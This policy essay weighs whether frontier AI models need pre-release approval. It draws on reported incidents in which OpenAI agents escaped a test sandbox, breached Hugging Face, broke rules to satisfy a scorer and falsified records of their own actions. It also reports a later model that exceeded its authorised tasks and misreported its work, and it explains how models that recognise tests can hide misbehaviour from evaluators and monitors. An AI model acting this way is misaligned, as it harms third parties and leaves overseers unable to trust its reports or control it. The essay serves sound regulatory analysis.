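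The evidence about motive has weaknesses. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse them. The written reasoning of the agents in the transcripts may also be incomplete. Those agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

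### Why approval before sale would have come too late

Under a rule like the one for medicines, OpenAI would have applied for approval only when it wanted to sell a model, so it would not have applied for the main model in the attack, which OpenAI (2026) describes as an internal research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, but without the product's safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A regulator might therefore have examined the product and approved it, perhaps correctly, while agents running on the same model were attacking Hugging Face.

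An approval rule could even lead to more accidents of this kind. A regulator would want to know how well a model can hack, and the most direct way to find out is to run something like ExploitGym with the safeguards off. The FDA reviews drug trial plans in advance because trials create a similar danger. The equivalent for AI would be a review before a company trains or tests a model that could do harm outside the company.

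Anthropic has had this problem too. It reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

### Use inside the company

A company's own employees use a model to write code and run experiments before its release, and sometimes the company never releases it. The model may have access to the company's systems and help to build its successor. The employees and any outside evaluators the company invites can see what the model does. California receives regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use, but they can include only what the company has noticed.

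OpenAI now decides on internal use separately. GPT-6 Astra had to undergo an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, and a bad result could have blocked its use inside the company (OpenAI). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI also assessed the behaviour of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before extending its internal use, and built a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

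Since the break-in, OpenAI has required automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, a research model in training got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This was a great improvement on July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. But the response still took well over 30 minutes, which matters if the alert was of the most severe kind.

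OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environment. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training. METR and Redwood also found several new weaknesses, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

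OpenAI set these rules for itself and can relax them. To oversee this stage, a regulator would first need to know which models exist, so companies would have to report when they start to train or use one above a certain level of capability. They would also have to keep records that an agent can't alter, and somebody outside the project would need the authority to stop a run. An inspector who saw the alert of 27 June could have asked why the test was continuing, but that would have achieved little if the staff on call could ignore her. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

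No official could approve every experiment at a large AI company, but a regulator could set conditions for the places where companies run them, such as isolation from the internet, constant monitoring and a named person who can stop a run. Under a similar arrangement, American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens register with the government, and inspectors check their facilities. The conditions would slow research, and OpenAI says its own new controls have already caused great cost and delay (OpenAI). Inspectors would also need considerable skill, because the agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated.

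### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. The main model in the July attack had also been designed to be persistent.

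OpenAI made the decision itself, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons. The company found the faults with its own tests, and an outside reviewer with only a few days might have missed them. It announced the decision just before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want to show new products.

OpenAI's next release shows the weakness of leaving release decisions to the developer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's own safety report, the new model's descriptions of its work more often leave out obstacles it met. In early tests, it also resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses requests and said it was investigating the omissions. These omissions sound similar to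 the inaccurate reporting that helped to stop GPT-6.1. They may be a much milder fault, but outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes the same measurements for both models and states its threshold for release.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release something soon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money. Nothing suggests that this led OpenAI to relax its standards, but a regulator would not have had the same commercial interest in a release. An approval rule would have made no difference to GPT-6.1, since OpenAI decided against releasing it. For GPT-6.2, a regulator could have demanded the missing comparison before the model went on sale. But it could not have decided whether OpenAI kept using a shelved model internally.

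### When a model recognises a test

These decisions depend on tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They can measure it by asking a model to tell records of tests from records of real use. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

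In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records, some from tests and some from real use. They scored the models with the same measure researchers used for the sepsis alarms, in this case the probability that a model rates a record of a test as more test-like than a record of real use. Guessing would score 50 percent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and found that the leading commercial ones scored well above that. The other 2026 figures in the table come from *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), and the 2025 figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's safety report on that model.

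| Year | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to distinguish tests from real use | 83% (people scored 92%) |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioning a possible test during an automated audit | About 13% of records |
| 2026 | Four open models, asked to distinguish tests from real use | 78 to 81% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 mentioning a possible test in one alignment evaluation | About 9% of records |
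| 2026 | Internal signs of recognition during a set of coding problems | About 26% of problems |
| 2026 | The same signs during a test of destructive coding | 16% |
| 2026 | The same signs in real conversations with Claude | Under 1% |

The drop from 13 to 9 percent doesn't show that Claude has become less aware of tests, because the two figures come from different tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counts of remarks about being tested may be unreliable. The internal signs are more informative because researchers looked for the same signs in tests and in real use. If the model suspected that every conversation was a test, the signs would also have been common in real conversations.

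Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism* cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and a 2026 study of open models in which doing so had at most a small effect on their answers.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test.

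| Share of tests the model recognises | Failures in 10,000 tests | Failures in 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| 26% | 296 | 400 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |
| All | 0 | 400 |

If the model recognises 26 percent of tests, the examiner underestimates the danger by about a quarter, which she could allow for. If it recognises 95 percent, her estimate is a twentieth of the true figure. She could correct the estimate if she knew how many tests the model had recognised. But if the model's output mentioned a suspicion of being tested in only 9 percent of all tests, and she relied on that figure, she would raise her estimate from 20 failures to 22, when the right answer is 400.

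Comparing two models' test results can be misleading if one model recognises tests more often than the other. Drug trials largely avoid a similar problem because patients' hopes affect the placebo group too, so their influence mostly cancels out. If two models are equally dangerous in use but behave safely whenever they recognise a test, and the old one recognises 26 percent of tests and the new one 95 percent, the new one will appear almost 15 times safer. OpenAI's favourable comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol may be misleading for this reason, since Astra more often suspected it was being tested. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests.

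Evaluation awareness can also make behaviour worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and broke the rules to try to satisfy its scorer. They might have been less dangerous in a product, where they would have had no scorer to study. A test can therefore exaggerate or conceal a danger, and an examiner may not know which has happened.

### Realistic tests, internal evidence and monitoring

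One response is to make tests harder to recognise, but testers would have to remove the signs of a test as well as make the task realistic. *EvalDetectBench* included GDPVAL, a set of professional tasks, and the models often differed in whether they classified these as tests. GPT-5.4 tended to disregard the signs of a test and judge by the task itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive.

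For agents, realism also conflicts with safety. Giving an agent a real internet connection or bank account removes a clue that it is being tested, but its mistakes can then harm real people. Replaying past requests is safer, though it works better for a chatbot that only answers questions than for an agent whose next step depends on the result of its last.

An examiner with white-box access can also suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check such methods, some researchers train a model to add harmless annotations to its code when it recognises a test, so they can find cases where it recognised the test without saying so. Commercial models have no such marker, so nobody can be sure how many cases a method misses in them.

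Developers can also train a model not to act covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that when OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this, covert behaviour fell but the models became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. The paper proposes an audit that limits its conclusions to what the tests support. For example, an examiner might report that an agent stayed within its permissions in simulated offices, without claiming that it would do so in a real one. Such a report would be more honest, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to approve the agent for real offices.

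Monitoring a model in use avoids much of the problem, because it records real behaviour. OpenAI monitors all customers' use of GPT-6 Astra for signs of misbehaviour, which takes significant computing power (OpenAI). But monitoring works only where a company switches it on, and OpenAI's monitors were not running on the July tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve them. The monitors also rely heavily on written reasoning, and Astra produces less of it than its predecessor.

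Even a good monitor may alert a company only after an agent has started to do damage, and the company may find some of the damage much later. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

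## Proposals for a regulator that must approve frontier models

OpenAI needed no American regulator's approval to release GPT-6.2 Astra, and it could have released GPT-6.1 without approval too. Researchers, politicians and several AI companies want somebody outside the developer to be able to block a release. Their proposals differ most on whether the developer must show that its model is safe before release or the government must show that it is dangerous.

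### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to a detailed scheme

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how complex and dangerous they were. Many would face only technical standards or disclosure rules. The agency could forbid the sale of the most opaque and dangerous ones until trials showed they were safe and effective.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in "An FDA for AI?" (2024). They define approval regulation as a rule that requires a minimum of experiments and bases permission to sell at least partly on the results. They think it fits best when a regulator can define the product, has some idea of what harm to expect, and can hold one company responsible, and when the harm doesn't spread from person to person. A new pill usually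 meets these conditions, but a frontier model changes whenever someone connects it to a new tool, and nobody can list its possible harms in advance. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it, and an attack carried out with it can harm people who have never used it. Carpenter and Ezell still think that experience with other AI rules, and better tests, could overcome some of the difficulties.

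*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a complete scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme covers any model that a developer plans to train with more computation than a set threshold.

The developer first applies for permission to train. It describes the model, gives a timetable, predicts how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that it has taken agreed safety and security measures. While the regulator monitors the training, the developer and regulator draw up requirements and a test for each. One requirement might be that the model gives novices no useful help in making a nerve agent, and the test might compare novices with and without the model. After training, the developer runs the tests and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions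 for release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The regulator can also use the developer's predictions to check whether the developer can foresee what it is building. If a half-trained model can already do what the developer expected only of the finished one, the regulator can ask for more caution before training continues.

If the training of OpenAI's research prototype crossed the threshold, this scheme would have given a regulator a say over the prototype well before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The regulator might still have missed the danger, as OpenAI did. *Certified Safe* itself lists unauthorised use inside a company among the scheme's main challenges.

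The report says that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, and offers this as evidence that certification works. That count leaves out the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software. An AI regulator that relied on developers to run and explain their own tests could be deceived in the same way.

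### Drugs, aircraft and stockbrokers

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023, wants AI companies to meet the standard for medicines. He said on a podcast in 2026 that a drug company has to convince the FDA by doing "about a billion dollars worth of work", and that this seemed the least we should have for AI, according to Financial Express. This standard would put the whole burden of proof on the developer, so a model would stay off the market if tests left its safety in doubt.

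In his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei argues that the United States needs binding AI regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, which oversees aviation. Developers would have to submit frontier models to testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of models that fell short. The essay appeared on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted his company's models. Amodei had earlier favoured disclosure, but he now argues that the risks are clearly here. He added that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act, as Turan (2026) reports.

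The comparison with aircraft is weaker because engineers can calculate whether a wing will hold, while AI developers have no equivalent calculation for a model's behaviour. An AI regulator modelled on the FAA would therefore have to rely on trials, much as the FDA does.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release a model in the United States.

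| | *Certified Safe* | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more computation than a set threshold | Frontier models |
| What starts a review | A plan to train the model | A planned release, up to 30 days ahead |
| Who must prove what | The developer must show that the model meets each requirement | Unclear |
| Who tests | The developer, with the regulator checking | The new body |
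| Who can refuse | The regulator, before training and again before release | Unclear |
| After release | The developer must keep up required safety measures | Unclear |

Requiring developers to take part in a review is weaker than requiring their models to pass it. If Hassabis's proposed body found that a model could help someone make a weapon and the developer wanted to release it anyway, somebody would need the power to block the release. Without that power, the body would review models but not approve them.

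The White House has rejected a licensing agency. Sriram Krishnan, its outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He said that making developers hire "a team of lawyers" before releasing a model would put "sand in the gears" of progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Weeks earlier, the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

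The administration was more open to a body funded by the industry. Two weeks after Krishnan's interview, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, similar to Hassabis's, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write. Technology leaders had complained that the recent steps to slow releases were arbitrary, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*. By October Bessent was calling on the industry to police itself. The president also set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Its report should appear around the beginning of February 2027.

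### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

The main proposals in Congress mostly let a developer release a model without permission but give the government some way to stop it. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Developers of frontier models would publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo reviews by private verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). An earlier draft, from June, required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

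Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to publish safety plans, test their models and report incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it.

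Suppose an evaluator concludes on a Monday that a model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps in making a dangerous virus. If she judges the risk to be imminent, she must tell the department by Thursday. The department must then show the judge a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The developer can reply that the virus is hard to grow, that its filters block such requests, or that other models give the same help.

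Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because she thought the safety data were inadequate. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not stop a model on that ground alone. It would have to produce evidence of danger about a system that the developer knows far better and that nobody can fully explain. Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies a much stricter rule, since a new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it.

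Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and CNA both describe the threshold of harm the government must show, but neither gives a minimum probability. A judge might dismiss a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people as too remote, even though it means 100 deaths on average. A 60 percent chance of killing 40 people means 24 deaths on average, and it could never meet the threshold at any probability because 40 deaths are too few.

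The draft also suits Anthropic, because it would restrict the kind of power that was used to take Fable 5 offline for 19 days. That isn't a reason to reject the requirement of a judge, since a court would demand the reasons that the June letter left out and can act quickly in an emergency. Having to prove a near-term catastrophe is a much greater obstacle than having to go before a judge.

The FRONTIER Act shares part of this weakness, because its emergency order also requires imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier. But the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act without a judge and would audit developers whether or not anyone suspected a catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable"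 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in 2026 that would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

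Unless the judge issues a temporary order, which side has to go to court determines whether a disputed model can be sold during the case. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to go to court, so the model would stay on sale throughout a 60-day case. Under the Senate's version, it would stay off the market for those 60 days. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

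### A shutdown law that leaves out the break-in behind it

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and to report certain serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the maximum rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from the system would owe a full year's earnings after 25 days.

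The bill probably wouldn't have covered the break-in that prompted it. It counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype.

The reason for the first exclusion is that companies might do less red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, if they had to report every success. But once an agent has left the test environment and entered someone else's servers, the victim suffers the same harm as if a product had done it. The bill could instead exempt misbehaviour only while its effects stay inside the test.

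The revenue requirement may leave another gap. The law would cover a system only if its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from that year, so a company could argue that the law didn't cover it yet, unless the department treated successive models as one system.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
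|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Frontier models, with heavier duties for larger developers | Very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending | Those with the most advanced abilities | Those that cost over $100 million to train and earned $500 million in the previous year |
| What triggers government action | Imminent catastrophic risk | Near-term risk above stated thresholds | A judgement that the model is unsafe | A serious incident outside testing |
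| Who must prove what | The government must find the risk | The government must convince a judge | The developer may have to show reasonable steps | The government responds to an incident |
| Who tests | Licensed verification organisations | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Undecided | No testing duty reported |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge | The government, subject to challenge in court | Department of Homeland Security |
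| After release | Audits and incident reports | Regular evaluations and incident reports | Not reported | Incident reports and a working shutdown mechanism |
| State in early December 2026 | In committee, under revision | Private draft | Talks stalled, no text published | In committee |

### Congress in December 2026

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add duties for developers that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the original would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

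The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, when Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lieu still wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January, after which any unfinished bill has to start again.

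Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a Trump veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas a final bill would contain. Public opinion may help a bill's supporters. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

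Two other proposals come closer to requiring approval before release. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who could return as its chair, published a framework under which federal experts would write safety standards and independent auditors would verify that a developer met them before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. But its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems, and existing models can already do both to some extent. The bill's reach would depend largely on how many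 of the criteria a system had to meet.

### Testing without an agreed standard

Opponents of licensing object that a regulator can't approve a model as safe when nobody agrees on how to measure safety. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, concedes that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Models soon reach the top score on existing tests, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may stop being accurate if the system changes the next day.

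The FRONTIER Act requires adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk and leaves the methods to the verification organisations. This postpones the disagreement over what counts as adequate. One organisation might accept a safeguard that 20 skilled attackers had failed to break in 50 hours each, while another might require 200 attackers.

A better reply is that every alternative to approval also needs a standard. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge has to decide which risks are foreseeable, and in a lawsuit, a jury has to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. But when the evidence is unclear, an approval rule keeps the model off the market, while the alternatives usually let it stay on. Until the science improves, this favours requiring approval for a short list of severe dangers that evaluators can test for, such as help with biological weapons, rather than for safety in general.

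### Foreign developers and open models

An American regulator could stop a Chinese company from selling an unapproved model in the United States, but it couldn't stop Americans from downloading one the company had already published. In Anthropic's tests, one such model, Kimi K2.7, matched the results that led to Fable's suspension. Supporters of lighter rules also worry about losing the lead to China. Representative Erin Houchin made this argument against a patchwork of state laws, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

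China's filing requirement weakens the argument that pre-release approval would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, because Chinese companies must also submit public chatbots for review. But the Chinese review is narrow, so a thorough American one could be a heavier burden.

If open models reach a dangerous ability six months after the best closed ones, refusing to approve a closed model keeps that ability from the public for about six months. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws, which might prevent a great deal of damage, but the protection would be temporary. A regulator would gain more by also reviewing domestic open models before publication. Definitions based on revenue could exclude some of these models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn too little from it to fall under the Kill Switch Act. Even if the Act did apply, the developer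 could not shut down copies that others had already downloaded.

### Delay, and rules that go out of date

Krishnan's complaint about sand in the gears is strongest if reviews form a queue. A 30-day review delays every model by a month, but it needn't lengthen the gap between models, because the developer can work on the next one in the meantime. But if five developers each submitted a model every two months and the regulator could finish only two reviews a month, six models would be waiting after a year, and a new applicant would wait three months for its review to begin. A deadline would help only if the regulator also had enough staff to meet it.

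Congress could also write a rule that a new training method makes useless. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) admits that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall. If better methods halved it every year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after four years, and its developer would escape the rules. Similarly, a law that required companies to monitor a model's written reasoning would have become less useful when GPT-6 Astra began to write down less of its reasoning.

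Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it licenses verifiers without fixing a single testing method in law. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities might eventually replace one based on computation. Both approaches are sensible, but they give officials or verifiers more discretion, which would make it harder for developers to predict what they had to do. Publishing each change and the reasons for it would keep some predictability.

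### Capture, and the shortage of independent experts

A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem economists call capture. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA guards against capture by giving public members a majority on its board, though some of those members may develop interests of their own. The article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use, but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe.

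The FRONTIER Act would rely on competition among verifiers and would let the government revoke the licences of those that did poor work. This would work for common failures but not for rare catastrophes. If a strict verifier's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2 percent chance, then after ten years the strict verifier has a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one an 82 percent chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by results, and developers would have a reason to prefer the lenient one. The government could assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose them, or have its own experts repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests.

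Large companies can also benefit from rules that burden their smaller rivals. A $50 million review would take 10 percent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, but 0.1 percent if it earns $50 billion. This is a reason for suspicion when the heads of large AI companies call for licensing, as Altman and Amodei both did in 2023. Thresholds reduce the problem by exempting small developers, and a regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue. The FDA already waives its fee for many small companies' first drug application. Hinton's billion dollars of work would be a much bigger barrier than any fee in these bills.

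The shortage of experts makes regulatory capture more likely, because most people who can test frontier models properly work for the companies that build them. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, according to FedScoop. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, the money would pay for 200 people and leave nothing for computing. A body like FINRA could offer higher salaries than the civil service, but its staff might expect to return to the industry. Experts also need a legal right to examine models, which Congress could create much faster than enough experts could be trained. Companies now grant access case by case and under confidentiality agreements.

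### Liability or resilience instead

Clayton argues that the United States already has consumer protection and product liability laws that can address harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Making companies pay for the damage they cause gives them a reason to prevent it, without requiring anyone to examine each model in advance. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would make lawsuits easier after cyberattacks by letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

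Liability can cover cases that approval before sale would miss. Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not OpenAI ever intended to sell the model that attacked it. But opacity is an obstacle if the victim has to prove that the developer was careless, because the developer holds the records and may not itself know why the agents acted as they did. A law could remove this obstacle by making the developer pay for the damage even if it had been careful.

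Even that rule fails for the worst disasters. A company with $50 billion in assets that caused $500 billion in damage could pay only a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to avoid the risk. Money also can't compensate people who have died. Liability therefore works best for frequent, limited harms, and pre-release approval for rare, enormous ones. Trahan supports both the CLAIM Act and the FRONTIER Act, which suggests she doesn't see the two approaches as rivals.

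Others want society to prepare for dangerous AI instead of trying to keep it off the market. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that governments should favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They warned that confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and make society depend on those companies' safeguards never failing.

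Resilience works against open and foreign models too. Once Anthropic's partners have used Mythos to repair a software flaw, for example, no model can exploit it. But a hospital may take months to install a repair, and a new vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a virus takes to spread. Cantwell's framework calls on government and industry to build defensive AI that detects attacks and repairs flaws, but it would still require an audit before a developer released a dangerous model.
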